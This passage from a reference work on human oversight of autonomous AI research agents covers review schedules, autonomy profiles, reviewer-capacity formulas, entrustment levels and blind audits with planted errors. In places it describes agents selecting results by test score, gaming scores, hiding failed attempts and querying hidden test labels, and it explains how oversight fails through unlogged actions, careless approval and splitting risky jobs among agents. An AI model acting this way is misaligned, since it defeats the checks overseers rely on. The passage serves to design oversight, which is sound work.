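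Only three papers reached the threshold under each of these schedules. Late-only review also produced fewer valid papers than full autonomy (six versus eight), although the two schedules were identical until the analysis of results. The late guidance probably didn't cause the missing measurements, so this gap gives some idea of how much the counts can vary by chance.

The schedule with three checkpoints had the same number of interventions but spread them over the run, and it produced five accepted papers rather than three. The difference is small but makes sense, because a reviewer can't repair the design at the end of a run or see the claims at the start. If a scientist has time for only two careful reviews, the best times are probably before the main experiment starts and before anyone else relies on the conclusions. The first review can save the most work, because a flaw in the design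 can make everything after it worthless.

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from human guidance. Its system, PaperClaw, fixes its main comparison and measure of success before it has any results, then tests one hypothesis at a time and adds new ones only in response to its measurements. A person can step in at any stage, for example to redirect the next hypothesis or ask for a new draft.

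Ye and colleagues compared a paper that PaperClaw completed alone with one that had human guidance. The text says both scored 7.0 out of 10, but the score table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. The papers were equally sound and experimentally rigorous, according to both the text and the table. The guided paper's main advantage was clearer writing. A third paper, from an autonomous run that stalled before measuring anything, scored only 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that human guidance mainly helps the weakest runs.

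This is a reasonable hypothesis, but there is little evidence for it. The two main papers were on different topics, and an AI judge scored them. The team also chose an autonomous run that had finished successfully, which excludes the runs most likely to need help. Nobody knows in advance which runs those are, so someone still has to check all of them at least briefly. A stalled run is easy to recognise because it has no results, but the cross-validation run would have been harder to spot because it had 51 recorded measures and a complete paper.

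The AutoResearchClaw results also don't fit the idea that guidance helps only when a run stalls. Among valid papers, the judge accepted two of eight produced with full autonomy and seven of eight produced with targeted guidance. The two systems and their judges differ too much to say which pattern is more typical. The judge that Ye and colleagues used gave example papers from AutoResearchClaw an overall score of 4.3, far below the 7.27 that Liu and colleagues report for their best schedule. The papers may not have been the same, but the gap is a reason not to compare scores between such experiments.

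### Reviewing many papers at once

Two careful reviews per paper may already be too many for a laboratory whose agents write several papers a day. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS), a publicly deployed research agent, started in February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a visual tool that helps people decide which of these papers to read.

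They applied AIMC to the first 103 papers and to the scores and comments of an AI reviewer, PaperReview.ai. Its seven views show:

- the distribution of review scores
- which weaknesses occur together
- which weaknesses are more common in low-scoring papers
- how weaknesses change over time
- how research themes change over time
- how scores differ between fields
- which papers combine novelty with a high score

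The views of weaknesses are probably the most useful, because they can reveal a fault in the agent that a reader of one paper would take for an isolated slip. Weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and poor statistical testing were more common in papers that scored below 5. As FARS wrote more papers, complaints about weak comparisons and missing detail became rarer, but complaints about testing on too narrow a range of tasks increased. A supervisor could respond by changing the agent's instructions once instead of correcting dozens of papers. However, the weaknesses and the scores come from the same AI reviews, so the link between them may reflect how the reviewer marks papers more than how good the papers are.

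The last view, the novelty-impact map, is meant to direct a reader's attention. "Impact" is the AI review score. For novelty, AIMC counts how often each of a paper's keywords appears in the collection and averages the inverse of these counts. A keyword that appears once contributes 1, and one that appears 20 times contributes 0.05. A paper can therefore count as novel because it uses unusual terms or is on a topic that FARS rarely covered, even if human researchers settled its question years ago. Pal and Mueller suggest that experts start with papers above the median on both measures.

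This will find promising papers more reliably than faulty ones. AIMC does not use traces, and the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did little better than chance when it had only the paper, so a paper whose results were selected by test score could easily receive a good review. Years of evidence supported the risk score in the MASAI trial, but nobody has shown that a low PaperReview.ai score predicts a methodological failure. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews could compound, and that domain experts have not yet evaluated the tool. They suggest that future versions could include traces and experiment logs.

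The scores also separate the papers poorly, since about three-quarters of the scores fall between 5 and 6. Pal and Mueller recommend spending more effort on borderline papers, but that could mean most of the collection. A laboratory that used the map to choose which papers to review would still need to review a random sample of the others in full, including their traces and code.

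## Setting review requirements from an autonomy profile

A laboratory whose agents finish several papers a day needs a rule for how closely people review each paper. The rule could be based on the agent's autonomy level, a grid that combines autonomy with the consequence of an error, the available external check, or the agent's record at the task. Each works well in some settings but leaves out something important.

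### Four bases for a review requirement

Review requirements are quickest to set from a single autonomy level. An organisation with hundreds of agents could sort them by level in a few days and review the most autonomous first. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) includes such a rule in a broader scheme. Any agent whose user can only observe goes into the highest of three risk tiers, whatever its other scores, and the controls for that tier include third-party validation.

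An autonomy level gives reviewers little idea of what to inspect. For example, The AI Scientist and CAMEO are both at L4 but need different kinds of inspection. The review requirement could also depend on who assigned the level, since coders often disagree about it.

A grid adds the consequence of an error, as the IMDRF grid does for medical software. *Software System Safety Process in 882E* (Smith, 2012) describes an older version from a US military standard. Engineers start with a known hazard and place the software in one of five categories, from autonomous control to no effect on safety. The category and the hazard's severity set a "level of rigor", or how deeply and broadly the team must analyse and test the software. Other grids specify only a kind of oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends that a person approve credit decisions beforehand but says monitoring may be enough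 for fraud detection.

The best evidence that a risk-based scheme can safely save effort comes from clinical trials. Monitors have often visited every hospital in a trial and compared all its data with patients' records. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to this extensive monitoring or to monitoring based on the trial's risk. Under the risk-based approach, a monitor in an intermediate-risk trial visited each site after it had recruited one or two patients. Monitors then visited sites with noticeable problems about three times a year and checked key data for at least half of their patients. They visited other sites about once a year and checked key data for at least a fifth of patients.

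Auditors who did not know which kind of monitoring a site had received then looked for serious violations, such as enrolling ineligible patients. Risk-adapted monitoring used less than half the resources of extensive monitoring, and violations were about as common. However, 996 of the 1,618 audited patients (62%) had at least one serious violation, so perhaps neither kind prevented much. The team excluded the highest-risk trials, where the two kinds of monitoring would have been nearly the same.

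A grid's main weakness is that it leaves out how likely an error is and whether something else would catch it. A computer-checked proof and an unchecked data analysis could fall in the same cell. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies monitored under the same risk classes and found fewer problems in the high-risk ones, perhaps because researchers plan those more carefully. A grid can also fail to distinguish between research agents. In the ARC framework, a high score on any of 12 dimensions puts an agent in the top tier, and a continuous autonomous feedback loop counts as high, so most agents that iterate without supervision would end up there.

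The third basis is the external check. Ding and colleagues rank checks by how well they establish a claim and how hard they are to game. Proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests, physical measurements or simulators, citations, and proxy scores. Human expert judgment ranks below all of these, and a model's opinion of its own work comes last.

Ding and colleagues also argue that autonomy should extend only as far as the weaker of two oversight mechanisms remains reliable. The first makes an agent's actions visible through logs and monitoring, and it fails when an action goes unrecorded. The second produces a verdict on work that people cannot judge directly, for example by having two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, and it fails when the verdict is confidently wrong. Neither mechanism can make up for the other's failure, so even a good verdict on the logged actions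 is little help if an important action is missing from the log.

Relying on an external check works best in mathematics, where a proof checker can replace most of the review. The main weakness of this approach is that many checks test only part of a claim. The faulty fly analysis, for example, still matched the known answer. A laboratory therefore needs to know what its own check would miss, as well as how that type of check generally ranks.

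The last basis for setting review requirements is the agent's record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that agents gain autonomy by performing well. This suits narrow tasks that an agent repeats many times and for which people can determine the correct answers, such as labelling a fly's steps.

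For open-ended studies, a clean record can be misleading because reviewers miss flaws. Suppose they examine 30 studies and find nothing wrong. The true flaw rate could still be as high as about 12% if they catch 80% of flawed studies, or 19% if they catch half (upper 95% limits). The record may also stop being relevant when the model, data or type of question changes.

### A procedure that combines them

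The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis of its sources, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The external check and the consequence of an error determine how much people review, and the autonomy profile adds specific things to inspect. The agent's record can later justify raising or lowering the requirement.

**1. Record the profile.** Do this for each task instead of for the whole product, and use settings and logs instead of the developer's description. Each dimension on which the agent has a lot of freedom, or on which its developer discloses little, adds something to the review:

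| What the profile shows | What it adds to the review |
|---|---|
| Initiative: the agent chooses the question | A person approves the question and checks for earlier answers before the main run |
| Judgment: the agent decides that its result is sound | Reviewers look for explanations the agent did not test |
| Execution: the agent acts without approval | A person approves irreversible steps, and software outside the agent's control enforces limits |
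| Iteration: the agent keeps trying to improve a score | Reviewers see the number of attempts, and a final test uses data the agent could not query |
| Disclosure: there is no usable trace or code | Someone repeats the analysis from the raw data |
| Run length: the agent makes many decisions between human checks | A person looks after the first few steps, then after a set number of decisions |

The additions for judgment and iteration deserve the most care, since these dimensions probably predict methodological failure best.

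The second step is to rate the consequence of a wrong result. The rating is low if an error would waste only the laboratory's time, moderate if other people will rely on the result, and high if an error could injure someone or cause irreversible damage. It should cover the next planned use of the result, and a new use should require a new rating.

The third step is to identify the external check. A check is strong if a false conclusion would fail it and the agent can't query it repeatedly. Reviewers should write down which parts of the claim the check does not test, because they need to inspect those parts themselves.

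**4. What people inspect and when.** A full review here covers the design, code, trace and claims. As the intervention experiments suggest, one main review takes place before the main experiment and the other before anyone relies on the conclusions.

| Consequence | Strong external check | Weak check or none |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Confirm that the check ran as planned; fully review a random 1 study in 10 | Fully review a random 1 study in 5 |
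| Moderate | Review every design; fully review a random 1 study in 5 | Review every design before the main run, and every conclusion against the trace before release |
| High | Do both reviews for every study and approve each irreversible step | Do the same, and repeat the work independently or collect new data before anyone acts on the result |

The shares are starting points. The 1 in 5 share is similar to the lighter checks in the trial by Brosteanu and colleagues, but they were checking patient data, which is a different task.

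**5. Testing reviewer capacity.** Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of outputs multiplied by the review time for each must not exceed the time reviewers have. If agents finish 20 studies a week and each needs a three-hour review, reviewers need 60 hours a week. A laboratory with only 20 hours should run fewer studies, or review a smaller share where the table allows it.

Shortening each review to one hour would satisfy the condition only nominally. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less valid on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that the amount of code passing through human review doesn't show how thorough the review was. Hiring more reviewers helps, but if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity would cover the growth for only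 about 2.6 years.

Reviewers also need clear responsibilities. When Gaube and colleagues tested an oversight documentation template on a hiring system, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of two overseers was responsible. A laboratory can reduce this risk by naming, for each agent, one person who can stop it.

### How many flawed studies get through

Suppose that agents produce *N* studies and a share *p* of them are flawed. If people review a random share *s* of the studies and catch a share *d* of the flawed ones they review, the expected number of flawed studies that pass is:

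*N* × *p* × (1 − *s* × *d*)

With 100 studies and a flaw rate of 30%, reviewing every study with *d* = 0.5 lets 15 flawed studies through. Reviewing 65% of them with *d* = 0.8 lets about 14 through. A thorough review of two-thirds of the studies is therefore about as good as a superficial review of all of them. For the same total hours, the thorough review is better only if it takes less than 1.6 times as long per study (0.8/0.5).

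The formula assumes that someone corrects or withdraws every flawed study the reviewers catch, and that reviewers don't spoil sound ones. It counts all flawed studies equally, however serious the flaw. It also treats *d* as fixed, although reviewers may catch a smaller share when flaws are rare or the workload is heavy.

The formula also assumes that studies are selected for review at random. If people choose which studies to review, *s* should be replaced by *t*, the share of all flawed studies that are in the reviewed group. If the 65 chosen studies include 90% of the flawed ones, about 8 flawed studies pass instead of 14. If a misleading selection rule includes only half of them, 18 pass, which is worse than reviewing everything superficially.

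*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much good targeting can help. The study used 720 answers, half of them wrong, to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Reviewers could check only 144 answers, or 20%. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed, while ranking by estimated risk left about 60%. This was almost the best possible result, since 360 answers were wrong.

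But some errors can't be corrected with the available evidence. Ranking by risk alone selected only about 43 wrong answers that could be corrected, compared with 102 when the ranking also considered how correctable and serious the errors were. The team created the errors deliberately, so real ones may be harder to rank.

Targeting worked less well in a test on real clinical trials. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) used warning signs, such as late forms and unusual rates of side effects, to choose 42 sites for a visit, and matched each with a site that had fewer. Monitors found a new serious problem at 88% of the chosen sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider (86% and 60%) when the count left out problems in renewing patients' consent, which a review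 committee had recommended excluding before the first analysis. A laboratory that targets its reviews should therefore keep some of them random, which also lets it estimate *t*.

Tests with planted errors give a rough idea of *d*. Human reviewers for the *BMJ* found only about three in ten. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports detection rates of 82% to 84% for the best systems on general issues, but three of the stronger systems caught only 57% to 73% of subtle errors.

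Together, the eleven systems that Litvak tested caught 93 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed fewer than one error in a thousand, so some errors are evidently hard for all of them. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. A checklist of what each report must contain would probably help more with omissions than a twelfth AI reviewer.

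A checker with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured them for an AI checker of published AI papers. The checker found 60% of planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of the mistakes it reported in unaltered papers. But they considered only about a third of the confirmed mistakes substantive, so a reviewer would still have to sort through many minor ones.

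*d* can also be low because reviewers check only part of a long paper. If one of a paper's 200 claims is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) therefore recommends increasing the number of checks with the number of claims, or limiting the length of the output.

A laboratory can estimate its own *d* by planting flaws in reports and removing them before release. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The flaws also need to be realistic. Litvak had to discard an initial set because the AI systems found the errors too easily.

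### Three delegations worked through

**A parameter search scored on hidden data.** An agent tunes the software that labels when a fly's leg touches the ground. A person sets the goal and the range of settings, and the agent tries 500 combinations overnight. The consequence of a mistake is low because it would only mean some relabelling. Hidden, hand-made labels are a strong check as long as the agent cannot repeatedly test settings against them. With 1,000 independent labels and a true accuracy of 90%, a score varies by about one percentage point by chance. If the agent scored 500 equally good settings on those labels, the best could look about three points better than it is.

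Before the run, a person confirms that no fly appears in both the tuning data and the test data. The agent can use the tuning score without limit, and nobody needs to approve individual settings. After the agent has finished, a separate program scores the winning settings once on the hidden labels. The report gives the number of attempts, and a person checks the log for any extra queries. One search in ten, chosen at random, gets a full review.

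In an open-ended reanalysis, an agent receives an existing ten-year health survey and has to find out what distinguishes people who develop diabetes. It chooses the hypotheses, variables and statistical models, and judges the results. Other researchers will rely on the paper, so an error would have moderate consequences. There is no strong external check, because the data already exist and the model may have been trained on earlier papers about them.

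The laboratory sets aside data from 30% of the participants before the agent starts. The agent explores the rest of the data and writes a plan that fixes the hypothesis, exclusions, control variables and model. A statistician and a diabetes researcher review the plan, and a separate program then runs the planned analysis once on the data set aside.

Splitting the data protects against chance findings but not against confounding, where a third factor produces a misleading link. For example, if night-shift workers are also poorer, night shifts could wrongly appear to cause diabetes in both parts of the data. The reviewers therefore list rival explanations themselves before reading the agent's list. Before release, they compare the main claims with the trace, check how many hypotheses the agent tried, and ask for the estimate under other reasonable analysis choices.

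Every study of this kind gets both reviews. If the reviews together take eight hours per study and the reviewers have 16 hours a week, the laboratory can release two such studies a week, however many the agent could write. If a health service later wants to use a finding to decide whom to screen, the consequence becomes high, and the finding needs a test on new data from another population.

**A programme that picks its own questions and controls laboratory equipment.** An agent chooses which battery materials to study and operates furnaces and measuring instruments for weeks. The consequence is high because a furnace can injure someone and rare ingredients may be impossible to replace. Measurements are a strong check on whether a material conducts electricity, a weaker one on whether the compound is new, and no check on whether the question was worth asking. One permission for the whole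 programme would hide these differences, so each part has its own requirement:

- Questions: a scientist approves each new line of research, using a literature search that the agent did not carry out.
- Equipment: the controller enforces limits on temperature, chemicals and quantities that the agent cannot edit. A person approves the first run of each new procedure and any step that would use up a rare sample.
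- Checkpoints: the programme stops for review after the first 10 experiments, then after every 50, and whenever an instrument or the main hypothesis changes. At the A-Lab's pace, 50 experiments would take two to three days.
- Conclusions: a specialist tests whether known compounds could explain the data, and people repeat the key measurements with a second technique before publication.
- Stopping: a named person on duty can halt the equipment at any time. If nobody is available, no new experiment starts.

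### Gaming, false precision and lost time

Developers might understate an agent's autonomy, or split a risky job among several agents that each look harmless. Logs make understatement harder. If they record a person approving 400 actions in ten minutes, the profile should treat those actions as unreviewed. To prevent splitting, the ARC framework gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member.

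Consequence ratings are easier to manipulate because they depend more on judgment. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme for financial firms, requires the head of the business line to rate an agent's potential harm and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the rating. A laboratory could similarly ask for a second rating from someone who does not benefit from the project.

*Recursive Governance* is also falsely precise. It rates harm from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5, but few people could consistently tell a harm rating of 6 from a 7. The table above has only three categories of consequence and two of external check, but its review shares are still judgments.

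The formula can also look more exact than it is. Reviewing 65 of 100 studies could let through about 5 flawed ones if *p* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.8, or about 34 if both are 0.5. The formula is more useful for choosing between review policies than for predicting a particular error rate, because with random selection the policy with the higher *s* × *d* lets through fewer flawed studies at any flaw rate.

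For some small tasks, review cancels the time saved by delegating. If a person can do an analysis in two hours and reviewing the agent's version takes three, delegation makes little sense. But if a study takes 40 hours by hand, and the agent's version needs two hours of preparation and eight of review, delegation saves 30 hours. Output still can't grow without limit. *NOVA* (2026) shows that when verification takes much more work than generation, the capacity to verify sets the pace of discovery. Once reviewers are fully occupied, a faster agent only adds to the work waiting for review.

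AI screening can shorten that queue by rejecting bad candidates before experts see them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many candidates experts must review for each valid one they receive:

1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *r*) / (*v*(1 − *f*))

Here *v* is the share of candidates that are valid, *r* is the share of invalid candidates that screening rejects, and *f* is the share of valid candidates that it rejects. If 10% of candidates are valid and there is no screening, experts review 10 candidates for each valid one.

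Nie and colleagues compared two ways of screening solutions to a set of competition mathematics problems while losing no more than 5% of the valid ones. Voting, in which a model judges each solution many times, rejected 38% of the invalid solutions. Their own system, which proposes specific errors and then checks whether each is real and serious, rejected 70%. If 10% of the candidates were valid, experts would review about 6.8 candidates for each valid one with voting and 3.8 with the new system.

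These problems had known solutions, so the team could measure both kinds of mistake. A laboratory would need a set of its own studies whose flaws experts had already identified before trusting such a filter to discard research.

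## Raising and lowering an agent's autonomy over time

The review that suits an agent in its first month may be too strict or too lax a year later. Teaching hospitals have a similar problem with trainee doctors, who begin by watching and eventually work alone. The hospitals have developed a formal way to decide when to reduce supervision.

### Entrustment in medical training

In 2005, Olle ten Cate of University Medical Center Utrecht introduced the entrustable professional activity, a piece of clinical work that supervisors can hand over to a trainee, such as a lumbar puncture in a child. Ten Cate explains in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) that supervisors ask whether they can trust the trainee to do that activity unsupervised, instead of only scoring general qualities such as professionalism. They answer by choosing one of five levels of supervision. The last column of the table adapts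 these levels to research agents.

| Level | What the trainee does | Possible equivalent for a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes without taking part | Suggests an analysis that a person carries out |
| 2 | Acts under direct supervision | Runs each step after a person approves it |
| 3 | Acts under indirect supervision | Runs alone, and a person reviews every result before anyone uses it |
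| 4 | Practises independently | Runs alone, and people review a random sample |
| 5 | Supervises junior trainees | Reviews the work of other agents |

Level 5 transfers worst, because an agent that does a task well may still share the blind spots of the agents it checks.

Supervisors trust a trainee with specific activities, because a trainee can be ready for one and not for another. In Taiwan's training for ear, nose and throat surgeons, the expected level for a third-year trainee is 4 for diseases of the nose and sinuses but 3 for diseases of the ear. Slides from a talk by ten Cate plot a separate competence curve for each of a trainee's activities and include the possibility that trust is lost. The individual case also matters. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making* raises the question of how closely a doctor should supervise a student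 who interviews a 29-year-old woman with a cough, and whether that should change for a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain.

In *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026) distinguish ad hoc decisions, which a supervisor can reverse the next day, from summative decisions, which resemble a licence to practise limited to one activity. They recommend that a team make summative decisions, using several sources of evidence. Approving one command from a research agent is an ad hoc decision. Switching on automatic approval, as experienced users of coding agents often do, is closer to a summative decision, but a single user can do it in seconds.

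Ten Cate's conditions for trust are ability, integrity, reliability and humility, which includes asking for help. A laboratory can assess the last three by measuring, for example, how often an agent's reports leave out failed attempts, how much its results vary between runs, and whether it stops when a step is outside its permission. An agent that gets the right answer but hides its failed attempts should stay at level 3.

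### How reliable the ratings are

A single rating of a trainee is weak evidence. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 trainees in the Taiwanese programme. Differences between trainees explained only 26.9% of the variation in ratings. The particular encounter and other unexplained factors accounted for 40.1%, and how strict each supervisor was, in general or towards a particular trainee, accounted for about 21%.

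The team then used a coefficient called phi to estimate how dependable an average of several ratings would be. Phi runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of variation in the averages that reflects real differences between trainees.

| Ratings | Supervisors | Activities | Settings | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 0.88 |

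More varied ratings can partly make up for having fewer of them. Across six activities and four settings, 20 ratings from eight supervisors were about as dependable as 30 ratings from six. Although 88% of trainees had at least 30 ratings, only 71% also had the variety shown in the table's third row.

Estimates from other programmes are very different. *There is no "too small" for frequent workplace-based assessment*, a study of trainee anaesthetists, projects that 12 ratings would be enough for a phi of 0.7, but that analysis included only 20 trainees. In *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?*, Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues (2024) ran 77 analyses of medical students at seven institutions and found that the number of ratings needed ranged from 3 to more than 560, with a median of 60. They concluded that the ratings were not consistently reliable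 enough for high-stakes decisions.

A dependable average can also be wrong if supervisors share a bias. In interviews for *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, supervisors were more likely to trust trainees who seemed assertive and confident. Bringing this habit to research agents is worrying because their reports can sound confident whatever the quality of the work. Studies also conflict on whether new surgeons' ratings in training predict how their patients fare.

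These results suggest that, for agents, 30 approvals from one scientist working on one dataset are much weaker evidence than they seem. The record should cover several reviewers, datasets and kinds of question within the permitted task.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers audit *n* runs and find no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. For small *p* it is approximately:

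*p* = 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty clean runs therefore cannot rule out a failure rate near 10% (3/30), though the agent's true rate may be much lower.

Reviewers also miss failures. If they catch only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes:

*p* = 3 / (*n* × *d*)

A laboratory can use the formula in reverse, by first deciding what failure rate it can tolerate and then working out how many clean audits it needs:

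| Failure rate to rule out | Reviewers catch all failures | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 38 | 60 |
| 5% | 60 | 75 | 120 |
| 1% | 300 | 375 | 600 |

If people fully review one study in five, an agent must complete 300 studies before they have audited 60. For many open-ended tasks, a laboratory will never collect enough evidence to rule out a 1% failure rate, so a high-consequence result needs its own review no matter how good the agent's record is.

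The formula assumes that the laboratory picks the audited runs at random and that the failure rate stays the same. Because agents' failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, 30 runs on similar questions may provide much less evidence than 30 independent runs.

### New models, tools and tasks

Unlike a trainee doctor, an agent can change overnight if its model is replaced. Earlier audits sampled the old model's failures, and the new model's can be very different, as the rates of invented results in AutoResearchEval were across models. A new tool can introduce failures that were impossible before, such as downloading the wrong dataset, and a new type of task may need checks that nobody has tried.

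The earlier evidence still has some value if the change is small. Suppose an agent had 60 clean audits with its old model and has 15 with the new one. Counting only the new audits gives an upper bound of 20%. Counting each old audit as a quarter of a new one lowers the bound to 10%. But nobody knows the right weight, and a laboratory that chose it after seeing the results could easily justify whatever it already wanted.

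Agents can also change without a new model. AutoResearchClaw saves lessons from failed runs and human feedback, and adds them to the instructions for later runs. By default, Liu and colleagues halve a lesson's weight every 30 days so that recent failures matter most, but an old mistake could return as its lesson fades. An audit from March may therefore be out of date by June even if nobody has changed the software.

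A predetermined change control plan lets the maker of an AI medical device get permission for specific future changes when it first applies to sell the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should describe each change, the method for developing and testing it, and its benefits and risks. The maker sets acceptance criteria in advance, and a change that meets them can go ahead without a new application.

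The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from a different scanner. FDA counts a failure to meet the criteria as a deviation from the plan, and a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the international regulators' forum has finalised a document to help other regulators adopt such plans.

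A laboratory could write a similar plan for the agent that labels when a fly's leg touches the ground. The plan might allow a new version of the language model if the new version labels 60 stored videos at least as accurately as the old one and makes no extra queries to the hidden labels. A person would then check the agent's labels on the first ten new videos for likely errors, such as labels shifted by one frame. The plan would not cover a different species or camera, so the agent would return to level 2 for that work.

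This is harder for open-ended research, because a new general-purpose model changes many behaviours at once and the laboratory may have no set of right answers to test it against. Regulators haven't settled the equivalent problem in medicine either. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

### Adaptive pausing and careless approval

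AutoResearchClaw adjusts its own checkpoints using a feature called SmartPause. At each stage, the system estimates its uncertainty and pauses for a person if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrules it and continues by itself at stages where the researcher nearly always approves.

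Raising an agent's autonomy as a researcher approves its decisions saves attention if the researcher checks carefully. But the approval rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of its decisions at one stage. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors will overrule it 8 times in 100, while one who catches 10% will overrule it once. The careful reviewer would also overrule an excellent agent, wrong in about 1% of its decisions, about once in 100, so the software can't distinguish an excellent agent from a careless reviewer using approvals alone.

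Careless approval can then reinforce itself. The agent pauses less, so the reviewer sees fewer of its decisions and has fewer chances to overrule it, and the approval record looks clean as a result. The uncertainty estimate offers little protection, since an agent can be confidently wrong. The comparison of seven schedules does not measure how serious this risk is, because its scripted reviewers could not become careless.

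### Blind audits and planted errors

A laboratory can break this loop by basing an agent's freedom on audits instead of everyday approvals. In a blind audit, a second reviewer examines a random sample of the agent's work, including work the first reviewer approved, without knowing the first verdict. The auditor also shouldn't know how much freedom the agent has earned. In *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers*, supervisors gave higher ratings to more experienced staff. This could reflect real skill, but according to the study, knowing someone's experience may bias the rating.

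Two independent reviews also give an estimate of how many flawed studies both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flawed studies, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If the first reviewer caught the same share of all flawed studies, there are about 20 in total (12/0.6). Together the reviewers found 16, so they missed about 4. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for everyone to see.

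A laboratory can use planted errors to estimate *d* and decide how much weight to give a reviewer's approvals. In the formula above, *n* × *d* is in effect the number of runs actually checked, so a careless reviewer's approvals do little to justify giving the agent more autonomy. If a reviewer approves 100 runs but catches only two of 20 planted errors, those approvals are worth about ten clean audits, and the upper bound is 30%. If the reviewer catches 16 of the 20, the bound is about 4%.

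A laboratory has to keep planting errors in reports, because a reviewer's attention can decline after a good first month. It might plant one error in every 20 reports, then reveal and remove it after the reviewer's verdict. The errors need to vary, or reviewers will learn to look for the planted kind and neglect the rest.

Planting good errors takes work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build tests from real software faults that let a training run finish but silently worsen the result. This is the right kind of fault to plant, but an AI judge criticised two of the tasks as textbook bugs that models had probably memorised. In another set of tests, files that should have been neutral gave away the answers. Li and colleagues also found that current research agents are not good enough at locating where an agent has gamed its score, which is a reason to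 keep people among the auditors.

### When to restore closer review

The table lists defensible triggers for closer review and the nearest evidence for each.

| Trigger | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| The model, tools, data source or type of task changes | Established practice for medical devices, but this is not a test of whether it catches more failures |
| Someone plans a more consequential use of the results | Device makers must reassess the risk category when the intended use changes; again, this is a rule and not a test |
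| An audit finds a serious methodological failure | Clinical-trial monitors visited sites with noticeable problems more often; a randomised trial supported the whole scheme but did not isolate this part |
| Warning signs appear in the logs, such as ignored alerts or extra queries to a test | In clinical trials, similar signs did not clearly distinguish sites with serious problems from others |
| A risk score marks one output as suspicious | The MASAI trial used a score to assign a second radiologist, and outcomes were no worse |
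| People overrule the agent more often | AutoResearchClaw uses this, but the published comparison did not isolate its effect |
| Reviewers catch too few planted errors | An inference from experiments in which people missed automation errors |

MASAI provides the strongest evidence, but no equally well-tested risk score exists for research agents. A change of model or task is probably the best trigger to adopt first, because a laboratory can detect it without judging the quality of results.

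The laboratory has to decide how many audit failures to tolerate before it resumes close review. Suppose reviewers audit 30 runs of each agent and catch every failure. If close review resumes after one failure, it will resume for 96% of agents with a 10% failure rate, but also for 45% of agents with a 2% rate. Waiting for a second failure lowers these figures to 82% and 12%. A reasonable compromise is to audit more runs after the first failure and return the agent to level 2 or 3 after the second. If an error would have serious consequences, one failure should be enough to return the agent to one of those levels.

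The closer review can be limited to the affected task, just as a trainee who struggles with ear surgery may continue to treat nosebleeds without supervision. It also needs to cover past work. For example, if an audit finds that an agent has been choosing results by their test scores, the laboratory should recheck already released studies that used the same method.

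## What companies, publishers and laws require

Laboratories that plant errors in reports or audit their agents blind do so voluntarily. Companies, publishers and governments have rules that apply to some of the same work, but most of these rules depend on how capable a model is, who signs the paper or where people use the system. Of the rules below, only the EU's AI Act explicitly ties the amount of oversight to autonomy, and it probably doesn't cover most research agents.

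### Capability thresholds at AI companies

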